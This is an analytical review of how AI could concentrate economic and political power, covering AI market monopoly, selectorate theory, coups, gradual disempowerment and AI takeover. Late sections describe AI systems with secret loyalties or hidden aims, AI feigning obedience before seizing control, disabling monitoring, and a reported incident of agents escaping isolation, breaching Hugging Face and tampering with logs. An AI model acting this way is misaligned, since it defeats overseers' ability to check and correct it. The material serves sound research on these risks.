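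Albrecht objects that even a worldwide tax might fall on workers. Savers who want the same return after tax will invest less, which leaves workers with fewer machines and lower wages. This matters most during a transition in which people still earn much of their income from work, and less in the economy Trammell and Patel are planning for, where people earn hardly any wages.

### The argument for a "capital singularity"

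In the example above, the group's higher return was an assumption. *Collective Bargaining in the Information Economy Can Address AI-Driven Power Concentration* (Vincent, Prewitt and Li, 2025) gives a reason why AI might make large pools of capital earn more than small ones. The argument starts from the fact that information costs almost nothing to copy, so competition drives its price towards zero. Journalists, researchers and inventors have earned money from it partly because copyright and patents restrict copying, and partly because it is hard to extract useful insights from a mass of information.

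Suppose a thousand investors all have AI systems that can read every published paper and find the same promising drug. Knowing about the drug no longer gives any of them an advantage, so the profit goes to whoever can pay for the trials and the factory. Investors therefore have a reason to pool their money. They also have a reason to let a few people or AI agents decide how to use it, because consulting every member may take too long. A pool that earns more attracts more money. Vincent and colleagues call the extreme result a "capital singularity", in which one or very few actors hold financial, informational and market power.

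Delegation is the more novel part of the argument, because it allows power to concentrate even when ownership doesn't. A million savers could own a fund in equal shares and still have no say in what it buys, whom it lobbies or which companies it closes.

Vincent and colleagues' conclusion depends on how much more a larger pool earns, but they offer no model or estimate of this. Pooling clearly helps ten investors with $100 million each to fund a drug that costs $1 billion to develop. It helps much less once the pool can afford every project worth funding. Several large pools with equally good AI would also bid against one another for the same projects, which would lower their returns. Vincent and colleagues acknowledge that the evidence on whether large funds outperform small ones is mixed, but they expect AI to give large funds the advantage. They call the resulting feedback loop an extreme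 outcome.

Their remedy is collective bargaining over data. Writers, scientists or patients would give control of their information to organisations they trust, which would negotiate with AI companies over payment and limits on its use. An AI company can do without any one writer's work, so a single writer has no leverage, but the company might struggle without the work of an entire profession. Governments would need to confirm that such groups don't break laws against cartels, and researchers would need better ways to estimate how much particular data improves a model.

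The bargaining works only if AI companies need the data and can't take it for free. News publishers have tried to stop them from taking it. *Concentrating Intelligence* (Korinek and Vipra, 2024) cites a finding that 79 percent of US news sites blocked OpenAI's data-collecting software. It is less certain that AI companies need the data, because they increasingly train AI on problems and data that other AI systems generate.

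### Why AI might tend towards monopoly

A market is a natural monopoly when one firm can supply it more cheaply than two or more can. Suppose a model costs $1 billion to train and $1 a year to run for each user. One company serving 100 million users in a year pays $11 per user. If two companies each train a model and serve half the users, each pays $21 per user. With these costs, a company with more users can always undercut one with fewer.

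Korinek and Vipra see this cost structure in AI and add economies of scope, since a developer can sell the same model for programming, travel planning and health advice. Training costs are also growing quickly. They use an estimate that spending on computing power for leading models roughly tripled each year over 15 years. If customers pay enough to cover $30 billion of training costs in total, the market can support 30 companies when a model costs $1 billion to train, but only three when it costs $10 billion. But the market is also growing, and Korinek and Vipra don't know whether it will grow faster than training costs.

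User data could add to the leader's advantage. A popular product collects more conversations, which the company uses to improve the product and attract more users. Korinek and Vipra agree that this effect is real but say user data isn't the main source of improvement. The data can even favour a trailing company, if each additional conversation improves a model less than the last. Users' habits may matter more, because people don't switch unless a rival is noticeably better.

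A company can also gain a monopoly by controlling inputs. When Korinek and Vipra wrote, nearly all developers depended on one company, Nvidia, for their chips. The best researchers want to work where there is plenty of computing power, so companies with more chips also attract talent. A cloud company that rents computers to a developer while building a competing model could use its control of those computers to put the developer at a disadvantage.

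Korinek and Vipra's experience shows how hard this market is to predict. In the first version of their paper, *Market Concentration Implications of Foundation Models* (2023), they described a market in which OpenAI's GPT-4 was well ahead, and expected a few companies to dominate the most advanced models. By November 2024, 16 developers had passed the original GPT-4. Users comparing answers from the top-ranked and fourth-ranked models preferred the top model's only about 58 percent of the time. Korinek and Vipra still warned about concentration, but as a later risk, because internet platforms had also competed fiercely for years before one or two won.

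### The case against alarm

In *AI Is not a Natural Monopoly* (2026), the philosopher Simon Goldstein and the law professor Peter Salib reject the comparison with earlier monopolies. They argue that a high training cost won't keep out many competitors if it soon falls, and they cite an estimate that the cost of training a model to a given level halves every eight months. At that rate, a model that costs $1 billion to train today would cost $125 million in two years. OpenAI spent over $100 million training GPT-4, and the Chinese company DeepSeek later trained a better model for about $5 million, though that figure excludes the cost of the research behind it.

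Combining their estimate with Korinek and Vipra's spending figure gives a rough idea of what a follower pays. If the leader spends $1 billion this year, it spent about $324 million last year, and matching last year's model now costs about $114 million. A company one year behind therefore pays only 11 percent as much as the leader. But if both trends continue, its bill also triples every year, so more and more companies can't afford to follow even at that fraction of the leader's costs.

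Goldstein and Salib also think user data has lost most of its importance. Developers now improve models largely through reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts hard problems and training strengthens whatever led to correct answers. Progress depends on engineers designing good problems, virtual environments for attempting them, and reliable ways to check the answers. A company with a billion users has no obvious advantage in this. Too much training on users' preferences can even make a model worse, as OpenAI found when one of its models began to flatter people. Goldstein and Salib accept that data from people may matter again for physical jobs, where a model might learn by directing someone on site, such as an electrician.

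This answers the argument from user data well, but it only partly answers the argument from fixed costs. Training environments are expensive to build, and a company can reuse them for every later model. If the best ones cost billions and stay secret, they could keep out competitors just as a hoard of data would.

Goldstein and Salib think even a market with few companies may serve the public well. They draw on the economists Philippe Aghion and Peter Howitt, who argue that companies innovate most when they face enough competition to keep improving but can still profit from what they invent. A market with about four developers at the frontier, and many others months behind, might be close to that point. Goldstein and Salib therefore oppose regulating AI companies' prices like those of water or electricity suppliers. But their argument is about prices and innovation, and four companies that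 compete hard for customers could still hold a great deal of power between them.

### What each side predicts for prices and profits

Both accounts allow for low prices and heavy losses now. They differ on what follows.

| | The market tips, as Korinek and Vipra fear | Followers keep up, as Goldstein and Salib expect |
|---|---|---|
| Price of the best model | Low while companies fight for users, then higher once rivals leave | Above running cost for some months, until others match it |
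| Price of older models | Stays above running cost if few alternatives survive | Falls close to running cost |
| Profits | Years of losses, then large and lasting profits for the survivors | Temporary profits on each new model |
| Leading companies | Fewer over time | Several, with frequent changes at the top |

Goldstein and Salib illustrate their argument with a scenario in which the world economy grows 10 percent a year until 2045. Four AI companies each take in $10 trillion a year but keep only 1 percent of it as profit, about the margin of a grocery store. Each company's $100 billion profit is a smaller share of world output than Google's is today. This result depends on the assumed margin, since at 30 percent each company would earn $3 trillion.

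Company accounts from 2026 give some support to both sides. In the second quarter, OpenAI had revenue of $6.7 billion and an operating loss of $12.3 billion, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic's revenue passed OpenAI's for the first time last quarter*. Anthropic had revenue of $11.6 billion and made its first operating profit. A separate PitchBook estimate (2026) put OpenAI's non-paying users at about 910 million. If user data decides who wins, it is hard to explain why a smaller rival overtook OpenAI in revenue.

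Anthropic's revenue rose to $17 billion in the third quarter, but higher costs returned the company to an operating loss, as Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*. PitchBook estimated that Anthropic kept about 44 percent of its second-quarter revenue after the direct costs of serving customers. Customers were therefore paying well above running cost, as they would early on under either account. A better test of the two accounts will be whether developers can still charge that much for a model after several others have matched it.

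If AI companies don't keep the gains, their suppliers might. *Anthropic's financials are surprisingly strong* (Williams, 2026) reports that Anthropic has committed to spend hundreds of billions of dollars on computing power from Amazon, Google and others. Goldstein and Salib leave chips and cloud computing out of their analysis, but accept that a monopolist in either market could capture the surplus. Consumers would also gain from cheaper goods if the businesses using AI compete with one another. If they don't, those businesses would earn higher profits instead. But competition among AI developers also lowers the price of replacing a worker, so it could move income from wages to capital faster than a monopolist that kept its prices high.

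## Political theory: why rulers need other people and what automation changes

Owning most of an economy does not by itself let someone rule it, because a ruler's orders take effect only when other people carry them out. Those people can refuse, stall or ask for something in return. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) starts from the point that even dictators depend on soldiers, civil servants and a working population, so some power stays spread through society. Political scientists had modelled this dependence long before anyone asked how AI would change it.

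### The price of support

Bueno de Mesquita, Morrow and colleagues developed selectorate theory to explain why some governments serve the public while others enrich a small circle. The selectorate is everyone with some chance of a say in choosing the leader. The winning coalition is the part of the selectorate whose support keeps the leader in office. In a democracy, adult citizens make up the selectorate, and the winning coalition is roughly a majority of voters. In a military junta, the selectorate might be the officer corps, and the winning coalition a few generals and colonels.

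The University of Chicago's *Institutions, Incentives, and Power* (2023), a teaching slide deck, presents a simple version of the model. Suppose a ruler has revenue of 100 and needs the support of 50 of the 200 people who could serve in a coalition. The ruler can supply clean water for 20, and it is worth 1 to each person in the country. Dividing the 20 among the 50 supporters would give each only 0.4, so water is the better way to keep them happy. If the ruler needs only 5 supporters, dividing the 20 gives each of them 4, and they would rather have the money. The rest of the country then goes without water, although neither the price of water nor the ruler's revenue has changed.

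A smaller coalition is also cheaper to keep. A rival has to tempt away one of the ruler's supporters, but can't credibly promise that person a place in the new coalition. The rival's best offer is to supply water and split the remaining 80 among the new supporters. With 50 places and 200 candidates, a defector has a one in four chance of receiving 1.6, which is worth 0.4 on average. With 5 places, the defector has a one in forty chance of receiving 16, which is again worth 0.4. Including the water, switching is worth 1.4 in both cases, and the ruler has to match that for each supporter.

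| | Ruler needs 50 supporters | Ruler needs 5 supporters |
|---|---|---|
| Spending on water | 20 | 0 |
| Payment to each supporter | 0.4 | 1.4 |
| Total spending | 40 | 7 |
| What the ruler keeps | 60 | 93 |
| What everyone else gets | 1 each | Nothing |

Each of the five supporters gets no more than each of the fifty did, and the ruler keeps all of the savings. The ruler can pay them so little because 195 other people could take their places. If only 10 people, including these five, could do the job, the ruler would have to pay the five a total of 50, since each would have an even chance of a place in the rival's coalition.

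The evidence that real governments behave this way is weaker than the arithmetic. Clarke and Stone (2008), in *Democracy and the Logic of Political Survival*, reran the theory's main statistical tests and found that the original method in effect left out whether a country was a democracy. When they controlled for democracy, 33 of 70 results lost statistical significance or reversed. The original estimate that the largest coalitions add nearly 13.5 years to life expectancy was more than four times too high. Small coalitions may therefore be associated with bad government partly because the countries that have them also lack free elections. A democracy in which AI made most supporters unnecessary would still have its elections and courts, at least at first.

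Leaders still have reason to want a smaller coalition. Democratic leaders keep their jobs about half as long as autocrats, according to *Political Survival and Endogenous Institutional Change* (Bueno de Mesquita and Smith, 2008). Supporters usually oppose a purge because none of them can be sure of surviving it, so a ruler has to carry it out before they can react. In July 1979, six days after becoming president of Iraq, Saddam Hussein called the country's leading officials to a meeting, announced a plot that he had probably made up, and named 68 of those present as members. Armed guards took the 68 out, the remaining officials cheered, and the regime later executed 22 of those removed.

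A ruler who planned to replace supporters with AI would face the same difficulty. Generals who expected to lose their positions to machines would have a strong reason to remove the ruler while the ruler still needed them. They might not act if the replacement came slowly, or if each general expected to keep their own position.

### Revolts and coups

People outside the coalition also have some power, because they can revolt. Acemoglu and Robinson (2000), in *Why Did the West Extend the Franchise?*, argue that nineteenth-century elites gave more people the vote to prevent revolution. Money alone would not have been enough. Suppose a revolt would be worth 20 to the poor after its costs, but they can organise one only in an unusual year, perhaps during a depression. The elite offers them 5 that year and promises the same for each of the next nine years. The ten payments would be worth 50, more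 than a revolt, but the poor expect them to stop once the threat of revolt has passed. Giving the poor the vote makes the promise believable, because they can use it to keep the payments going.

If the poor could revolt in any year, the elite might simply keep paying them, but if the poor could never revolt, the elite would not need to offer money or votes. AI that could identify organisers early and police the streets without human officers would move a country towards the second case. But revolt was probably never the only route to democracy, and Democratic Audit's *The threat of revolution can play a pivotal role in spurring democratisation* notes that many large demonstrations brought no obvious reform.

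Bueno de Mesquita and Smith object that Acemoglu and Robinson leave out some of the elite's choices. A ruler can buy off part of the opposition, or make it harder for the rest to organise. A free press and freedom of assembly help people work productively, which brings in taxes, but they also help people rebel. In one of Bueno de Mesquita and Smith's numerical examples, a ruler who needs fewer than 39 supporters faces no serious threat, because people have too little freedom to organise. A ruler who needs more than 662 provides people with so much that few want to rebel. Rulers between these sizes do face a serious threat. Those who need up to 494 supporters respond by restricting freedoms, while those who need more extend them.

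The choice also depends on where the government gets its money. Bueno de Mesquita and Smith write its revenue as

*R* + *N* × *r* × *f*(*g*)

where *N* is the number of residents, *r* is the tax rate, and *f*(*g*) is how much each resident produces when the government supplies public goods *g*. *R* is income that needs little work from residents, such as oil money or foreign aid. Suppose a government collects 100 and a ban on public meetings and independent newspapers would lower people's output by 30 percent. If all the revenue comes from taxing residents, the ban costs the government 30. If 90 comes from oil, the ban costs only 3. Revenue from AI could have the same effect as oil, provided that the AI companies could themselves prosper without those freedoms.

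Rulers also have to worry about their own armies. In *Seizing Power*, Singh draws on 300 hours of interviews with coup participants and a record of 471 attempts between 1950 and 2000. Singh treats a coup as a coordination game, in which each person's best choice depends on what the others do. The review in War on the Rocks contrasts this with seeing coups as battles, which the stronger side wins, or as violent elections, which the more popular side wins. If 100 officers each want to be on the winning side, the rest will join a coup when they believe 60 already have, but the coup will collapse when they believe only 40 have, even if every officer's opinion of the government is the same in both cases. Plotters therefore try to look as though they are already in control.

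Loyalty can matter as well. The Strategy Bridge's *#Reviewing Seizing Power* points to one of Singh's own cases, in which the plotters failed because mid-level officers who supported the government arrested them. On either account, the outcome depends on what many officers believe or value. If one commander had robots that obeyed him or her, those officers would no longer decide the outcome. If several commanders had robots, though, each would still have to guess what the others would do.

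### What an AI workforce could replace

These models give four groups some hold over a ruler. AI would weaken each group in a different way.

| Whom the ruler needs | How they can resist | What AI would have to do | What could still limit the ruler |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soldiers and police | Refuse to fire, or change sides | Operate weapons and patrols without human crews | Human units, and machines under other commanders |
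| Officials | Delay, leak or resign | Run agencies and carry out orders | Judges, auditors and local governments |
| Workers | Strike | Do physical work as well as office work | Repair crews and foreign suppliers |
| Taxpayers | Earn less, hide income or leave | Produce enough income to fund the state | The companies that own the AI |

None of these groups would lose leverage in proportion to the jobs it lost. Suppose a port employs 1,000 people and AI takes over the work of 950. Those 950 can no longer threaten to strike, but if the port can't run without the other 50, those 50 can still close it. They may have more leverage than before, because fewer people have to agree. But the owner could pay 50 people very well not to strike, and they might not use their leverage for anyone else.

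Automating soldiers is more worrying because a ruler doesn't have to replace the whole army. Forethought notes that coups have succeeded with only a few battalions when the plotters kept other forces from intervening. A small automated force might therefore help someone seize power long before machines could replace most soldiers. But it would still have to keep control of a country whose other military units, officials and courts might refuse to recognise the new government.

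### Where the comparison with oil fits

A government that no longer needed most of its taxpayers might come to resemble an oil state. *The Intelligence Curse* (Drago and Laine, 2025) bases its argument on this comparison. Rentier states get most of their money from a source such as oil instead of from their people's work. Better schools and fairer courts bring such a government little extra revenue, so it has less reason to provide them. Drago and Laine expect AI to take away this incentive from other governments too, and to end employers' need to compete for staff with high pay.

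Changes in where governments get their revenue could show whether AI is making them more like oil states. *The Intelligence Curse* gives oil's share of government revenue as about 30 percent in Norway and 75 percent in Saudi Arabia. In 2022, corporate taxes of all kinds supplied 11.5 percent of revenue in the average member of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. A large rise in that share, coming mainly from AI companies and the businesses that use their systems, would be a sign that this shift had begun.

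Even then, the source of revenue would not determine how a government treated its people. Norway was a stable democracy with a capable and largely honest civil service before it found oil. Its oil fund is now worth over $1.7 trillion, or more than $300,000 per person. Masi and Ricciuti (2019), whom Drago and Laine cite, found that most countries became less democratic after discovering oil, but that those already fairly democratic did not. Today's leading AI companies are mostly in countries that, like Norway, had elections and independent courts before the new revenue arrived, though China is an important exception.

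Autocracies have also used oil money in very different ways. Oman and Equatorial Guinea each had resource income of slightly more than $8,000 per person between 1995 and 2014, and each had kept the same ruler since the 1970s. Between 1971 and 2010, child deaths per thousand births fell from 159 to 9 in Oman but only from 263 to 109 in Equatorial Guinea, where most people remained very poor. Eibl and Hertog, the political scientists who made this comparison, argue that rulers share oil wealth when they face a credible threat of revolt. Drago and Laine doubt that the threat of revolt would protect people from a government with advanced AI, which could find rebels early and use autonomous drones against them.

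AI could be worse than oil in some respects, because an oil state still needs people to staff its ministries and army. Oil also runs out, which gives Saudi Arabia a reason to develop businesses that depend on its people's skills. But a government can take charge of oil in the ground, whereas AI income goes first to companies that can lobby or move abroad. A government that relied on a few such companies might neglect its citizens and still be in a weak position.

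An oil state can also sell to foreigners no matter what happens to its own people's incomes. But AI companies sell to businesses that need customers with money to spend. Drago and Laine reply that companies, governments and rich individuals could buy from one another, for instance data centres, weapons or a colony on Mars. That seems possible, though it would need an economy very different from today's.

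The argument is least convincing when it concludes that citizens will lose public services because rulers have a weaker incentive to provide them. Rich democracies spend heavily on pensioners, most of whom will never work again, because pensioners vote and other people expect to grow old. Citizens without jobs could vote too. The danger is greater if they lose their economic value and their political rights together, or if the government can ignore the vote.

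### Three routes to an obedient AI workforce

*AI-Enabled Coups* describes how a few people could gain that kind of command. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar consider AI far more capable than any that existed in April 2025, able to surpass top experts in fields such as military research and strategy. They also assume robots that can fully replace soldiers. Their three risk factors are AI that is openly loyal to an institution's leader, AI with secret loyalties, and exclusive access to the most powerful systems.

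Open loyalty could arise without anyone planning a coup. In one of Forethought's scenarios, a government buys robot soldiers during a crisis with a rival country. Developers train the robots to follow both the law and the head of state, but nobody settles what they should do when the two conflict. As a result, the robots will in some circumstances obey illegal orders from the head of state that human soldiers might refuse.

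Armed forces have strong reasons to prevent this, and lawmakers would examine military AI more closely than most other systems. Forethought accepts that AI won't be slavishly loyal to leaders by default, but worries that a war could rush the decision and that it may be unclear what obeying the law means when a court and a president disagree. Commanders would also resist giving an AI system much discretion, because one that refused orders too readily would be less useful in combat.

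An AI system with a secret loyalty would do its official job while covertly favouring one person or group. Researchers at Forethought think company leaders pose the greatest risk, especially if they have already replaced the staff who might notice. Because AI systems help to build their successors, a secret loyalty might also pass from one generation to the next and eventually reach systems bought by governments. In April 2025 the Forethought researchers judged that inserting one into a prominent model unnoticed would be very difficult, although models had already been trained to conceal their aims. Better AI would help people hide such loyalties, but it could also help auditors find them.

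Exclusive access means a few people can use AI that is much better than anyone else's. This could happen if one company pulls ahead of its competitors or a government merges several projects into one. Access can also narrow inside a company. If a model is dangerous, its developer may sensibly keep it from the public and most employees, while senior executives insist on using it without restrictions. Fewer people would then be able to check those executives, even if the limits were meant to guard against terrorists or foreign spies.

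Open loyalty to a leader, secret loyalty, and exclusive access to capable AI each make the others easier to bring about. Staff might refuse to insert a secret loyalty, but AI that openly obeys the chief executive could do it for them. A president with exclusive access to an excellent AI adviser could use it to argue for robots that obey the president. Secretly loyal AI could work less well for everyone except the person it secretly serves, giving that person better access than people who seem to have the same system.

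Rivals with equally good AI could interrupt all of this by detecting a hidden loyalty, defending computer networks or offering the government a different supplier. Forethought agrees that the risk is much higher with a single leading project, but still sees a serious risk with several, since a head of state could command systems from all of them. Established democracies also start from a strong position, because they have almost never had military coups. Their soldiers are loyal to democratic institutions and expect other soldiers to be loyal too, as Singh's model would require. Robots without such loyalties would weaken that protection.

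Forethought's authors propose several safeguards:

- Developers should train AI to follow the law and to refuse to help insert secret loyalties.
- Independent auditors should be able to examine models and their training data.
- Armed forces should buy from several suppliers, and no single person should command enough AI systems to stage a coup.
- Developers should share powerful capabilities with several trusted groups, including legislators, when a public release would be unsafe.

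A determined leader could remove some of these safeguards, but removing others would require the consent of a supplier or another branch of government. Forethought also expects that many people would consider seizing power only if an easy opportunity appeared, so safeguards could help even if a determined plotter might overcome them.

### From market power to political power

The heads of an AI company could gain a great deal of political power without a coup, through the "Medici vicious circle", in which a company uses money to gain political influence and uses that influence to make more money. A company can influence officials with the prospect of a later job, but only if it looks certain to survive. Zingales notes that in the 2008 financial crisis, JP Morgan Chase could promise officials jobs more credibly than Citigroup could.

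A dominant company most fears losing its profits to politicians when it leads because it was first rather than because it is better. A government could then give the business to somebody else with little harm to the economy. An AI developer with loyal customers but an ordinary model would therefore have more reason to spend money on lobbying than a developer whose model nobody could match.

The merger that created Citigroup shows how hard it is to prove such influence. Citicorp, a bank, and Travelers, an insurer, announced the deal in 1998, when American law still barred banks from merging with insurers. Travelers's chief executive said that talks with officials had convinced the companies this would not be a problem. Treasury Secretary Rubin pressed fellow Democrats to change the law. He left office in July 1999, the day after the House passed its version of the change, and joined Citigroup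 that October on $15 million a year. Zingales presents this as an example of corporate influence. The order of events doesn't prove that anyone struck a bargain, and Rubin may have supported the change on its merits.

Independent courts and prosecutors can break the circle, and so can a free press, limits on campaign donations and a public that distrusts big business. Zingales doesn't want the state to be too strong either, because a government that can seize any company is also dangerous. AIER, an American research institute that favours free markets, published the objection that Zingales overlooks governments that take control of companies but leave them privately owned. Such a government could acquire an AI surveillance system or an AI workforce without building it.

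AI's suppliers may also be better placed to use market power than the companies that build the models. Akimitsu (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, applies Zingales's argument to the supplies that AI depends on, and finds much tighter control over chip-making machines, chip packaging and certain minerals. Many of these suppliers are outside the US, and some answer to other governments. They could demand a great deal from an American developer or the US government, which makes it harder for any one company to run the whole circle by itself. Akimitsu also repeats economists' warning that firms in a market with few competitors don't always have much power.

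### Concentration without a coup

Hadshar's account for 80,000 Hours adds public understanding to this loop. Wealth helps people gain political influence and makes it easier to carry out a power grab, which means seizing control of an institution illegitimately. Someone who has taken over a company or a government agency can use it to gain more wealth and control what others learn. The less people understand about what is happening, the less able they are to stop either process. Hadshar thinks one of these forces alone might be enough to concentrate power, but worries most about the combination.

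Power can become concentrated without any single step looking like a seizure of power. Suppose the founder of an AI company pushes aside its independent board and then wins a contract to advise government departments. Most people learn about the contract from AI assistants, and the company makes the most popular one. That assistant plays down the risks, perhaps only because nobody checked whether its training had made it favour its maker. Few voters complain, so legislators move on to other issues.

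Events might also move too fast for elections. If AI made the economy and technology change ten times as fast as they do now, a four-year term would contain forty years of change at today's pace. Voters could still remove a government, but it might already have made decisions its successor couldn't undo. The speed would also help those with the best AI, because they could follow events that confused everyone else.

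Damage to public understanding is the least studied part of Hadshar's account, and she doesn't expect it to produce extreme concentration of power by itself. People may already be quite good at resisting manipulation, and experiments can test only some of the ways AI might persuade them. If several companies offer assistants, people can compare their answers. Journalists, opposition parties and courts can use AI to search contracts or trace payments. AI could also help large groups of citizens work out what they agree on, which might make government more democratic.

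Existing power holders would resist as well, and they already have armies, laws and money. A legislature can refuse to fund a contract, and a court can restore an independent board. But some of these power holders would be presidents and chief executives, who are also among those best placed to concentrate power. A government might take over a company's AI to stop the company from growing too strong, which could leave a few officials with that power instead.

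### Why such a regime might last

A dictatorship could last much longer if AI removed most of the dangers that usually end such regimes. As a rough example, suppose that each year a regime has a 3 percent chance of falling to its own generals or officials, a 2 percent chance of ending with the ruler's death, a 1 percent chance of falling to a revolt, and a 1 percent chance of foreign defeat. It would have about an even chance of surviving for ten years. If AI removed every danger except foreign defeat, it would have an even chance of surviving for 69 years.

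That would be a very long dictatorship, but it would still probably fall within a century. To last indefinitely, the regime would have to remove the foreign danger too. 80,000 Hours raises the possibility of a single power that dominates the world and has no outside enemies. Without such dominance, other countries could improve their own AI, shelter exiles or cut off supplies, and a regime that fell behind them might have to reform or risk defeat.

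A long rule might also get worse with time. Melnick, Smith and Bueno de Mesquita (2023), in *Political Life Cycles*, find that leaders provide fewer public goods and freedoms the longer they stay in power, though the size of the coalition matters more. On the other hand, dictators repress people partly because they fear losing power, so one who had nothing to fear might allow more free speech and share enough wealth to make most people comfortable. But those people would still have no way to object if the ruler changed course.

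AI would not easily remove the danger that a ruler's death poses to the regime. AI systems could go on enforcing a dead ruler's wishes, but they would face situations the ruler had never considered, and the ruler's heirs might disagree about what the instructions meant. The regime would also need newer AI to keep up with foreign rivals. Each replacement would give someone a chance to change whom the systems obeyed, unless the old systems could reliably pass on their loyalty.

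A ruler might not trust AI systems. If the systems only appeared obedient, a coup that relied on them could end with the AI in charge. Fear of this could deter some people from attempting a coup, but it would not deter someone who wrongly believed the systems were safe. A cautious ruler would want experts to inspect the AI, and few people might be able to do that. Supporters are more expensive when there are fewer candidates to replace them. In the selectorate model, a ruler who needs five supporters pays 7 in total if there are 200 candidates, but 50 if there are only 10. The ruler could have AI do the inspection instead, but would then have to trust the AI doing it.

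## Arguments that this is a separate risk from AI takeover

A power grab by a few people could end in an AI takeover if the coup leader's AI turned out to be disloyal. Tom Davidson, who co-wrote *AI-Enabled Coups*, thinks the two risks have much the same structure and describes each in three steps. Gradual disempowerment also fits these steps, although it may leave no human in charge.

| Step | AI takeover | Seizure by a small group | Gradual disempowerment |
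|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | People develop superhuman AI | People develop superhuman AI | AI becomes better or cheaper than people at most work |
| 2 | The AI is misaligned, meaning that it pursues goals its developers did not intend | A small group controls the AI | Companies, governments and individuals hand over more and more decisions to AI |
| 3 | The AI seizes power for itself | The AI seizes power for the group | People in general lose influence, perhaps including those who own the AI |

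AI takeover and seizure of power by a small group differ at the second step, which determines whose goals the AI serves, but otherwise they look alike. For example, an AI system able to break into a country's military robots could use them for itself or for its owner, and the soldiers facing the robots might not know which.

Gradual disempowerment could happen without any person or AI plotting it. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) starts from the ways people keep economies, cultures and governments working in their interests. People do this deliberately when they vote, strike or choose what to buy, but they also have influence without trying, because these systems need their work. In the United States, about 60 percent of GDP pays for labour and consumer spending makes up about 70 percent, so the economy consists mostly of people producing things for other people. If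 AI did the work, less money would reach consumers, and companies would have less reason to make what consumers want.

Competition could lead people to hand control to AI even if everyone disliked the result. For example, two shipping companies might use AI to plan their routes. If one requires a manager to approve each change and the other lets the AI decide, the second saves time and takes the first's customers, even though nobody at either company wanted to give up control of shipping. Kulveit and colleagues expect similar pressure in investment, government and culture. People might stay well off while losing influence, or they might struggle to afford necessities because AI-run businesses outbid them for land and energy.

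The owners of the AI could gain at first as workers lost out, which could look just like concentration of power. But owners face the same competition, and one who insisted on understanding every decision would earn less than one who didn't. Owners hold power only if they can still change course. For example, ten owners hold power if their companies would build hospitals instead of data centres when told to, but they have lost it, as workers have, if any owner who tried this would go bankrupt or couldn't tell whether the company had obeyed.

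### How alignment could make concentration worse

Alignment research tries to make AI systems do what people want, but people want different things. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) expect states and leaders to demand AI that serves them rather than humanity. Competition would favour whoever prioritised gaining power, so an AI system could help cause a catastrophe while doing what its owner asked. Solving alignment in this sense would leave the risk of concentrated power in place.

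Better alignment research could increase the risk that a small group seizes power, because it makes it more likely that somebody will have obedient AI to do it with. Suppose there is a 20 percent chance that nobody can control advanced AI, and that this leads to an AI takeover. If people can control it, there is a 10 percent chance that a small group uses it to seize power. The overall chance of a seizure by a small group is then 8 percent. If better alignment research cuts the chance of losing control to 5 percent, the chance of a seizure by a small group rises to 9.5 percent.

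The research is still worth doing in this example, since it lowers the chance that one or the other happens from 28 percent to 14.5 percent. But reliable AI might tempt more people to try to seize power. If both outcomes are equally bad, the research would do more harm than good once the chance of a seizure with controllable AI rose from 10 percent to more than about 24 percent.

These arguments assume that alignment means obedience. Developers also try to give AI systems values of their own, so that a system refuses to help build a bomb no matter who asks. A system that refused to help with a coup would lower both risks. But a system firm enough to resist a coup leader might also resist people trying to correct a mistake in its values. Whoever chooses those values also gains power by doing so.

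Developers sometimes make versions of their models that don't refuse requests, for example to test how dangerous the models could be. Anyone who controls such a version has an AI obedient enough to help with a coup, even if the public version would refuse. A developer could reduce this danger by removing refusals only for a particular test and deleting the altered model afterwards.

### Different culprits and weaker AI

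An AI takeover would be a disaster for the company that caused it, so its managers have a strong reason to want the AI under control, though they might be careless or rushed. With concentration of power, the people best placed to prevent it may be the ones who would benefit. A chief executive who is told that a model has hidden goals has a reason to fix it, but may have no reason to act on a warning that the company is becoming too powerful.

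Fear of concentrated power can also make power more concentrated. A leader who expects a rival to seize power with AI may try to seize it first, or put allies in charge of the AI companies. But few of the people who try this could end up in power, and allies can turn on one another. So most leaders would be safer supporting limits that bind everyone, if they agree to them before anyone has a clear lead.

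The motives differ less when companies or countries are racing. A company that skips safety tests to keep up with a competitor might cause an AI takeover nobody wanted, and a government that gives one company special powers during a race might concentrate power without meaning to. Slowing the race would help in both cases.

Power concentration could also begin with much weaker AI than a takeover would require. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) examines five things that help an AI system cause harm by itself: capability, autonomy, access to the outside world, the ability to keep operating, and skill at strategy. A human user can supply most of these. For example, a president who wants to monitor the opposition already has access to police records, years to act, and advisers to plan the campaign, so the AI only has to read a few million messages.

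Loss of control can begin early too. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) describes an incident in which roughly 1,200 AI agents at OpenAI were supposed to complete cybersecurity tests in isolation from one another. Instead, they coordinated through a makeshift message board, got onto the internet without permission, broke into the AI company Hugging Face and tried to tamper with the records of their actions. This was far from a takeover, just as a president reading the opposition's messages is far from permanent rule. With weaker AI, it is therefore easier to see how power concentration could start than how it could become extreme.

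### Where the two risks overlap

Someone who uses AI to seize power has to give it a lot of freedom. A developer can normally have employees check what an AI system is doing, but a coup leader can't easily do this because most employees would oppose the coup and might report it. The leader also has to connect the AI to weapons, communications or government computers, and may have to turn off the monitoring that would reveal the plot. A misaligned AI system seeking power for itself would benefit from each of these steps.

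After a leader uses AI to seize power, outside observers might find it hard to tell whether the leader or the AI is in control, because they would see a dictatorship in both cases. An AI in control could keep the leader in office because other governments prefer to deal with a human, and remove the leader once this stopped being useful. Until then, the AI would carry out the leader's orders exactly as if it were loyal.

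The two risks can also share a cause. Chan and colleagues argue that an intelligence explosion would increase both by making AI far more capable before people could adapt. Whether such an explosion happens depends largely on what they call the returns to research effort, or *r*. If *r* is above 1, the AI research workforce grows faster than the difficulty of new discoveries, and progress speeds up. They cite central estimates between 1.2 and 1.9 for three areas of AI research. If *r* stayed that high and nothing else slowed progress, it would be ten times as fast within about 18 months of full automation. But many things could slow it, such as shortages of computing power and training runs that take three months or more.

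Automated research would also remove the human researchers who might catch an AI system sabotaging its successor, or a chief executive building a secret loyalty into one. Chan and colleagues expect checks on power outside the company to work only while nobody can vastly out-think and outmanoeuvre everyone else. A court or a rival state would face much the same problem whether that party was an AI system or the person commanding it.

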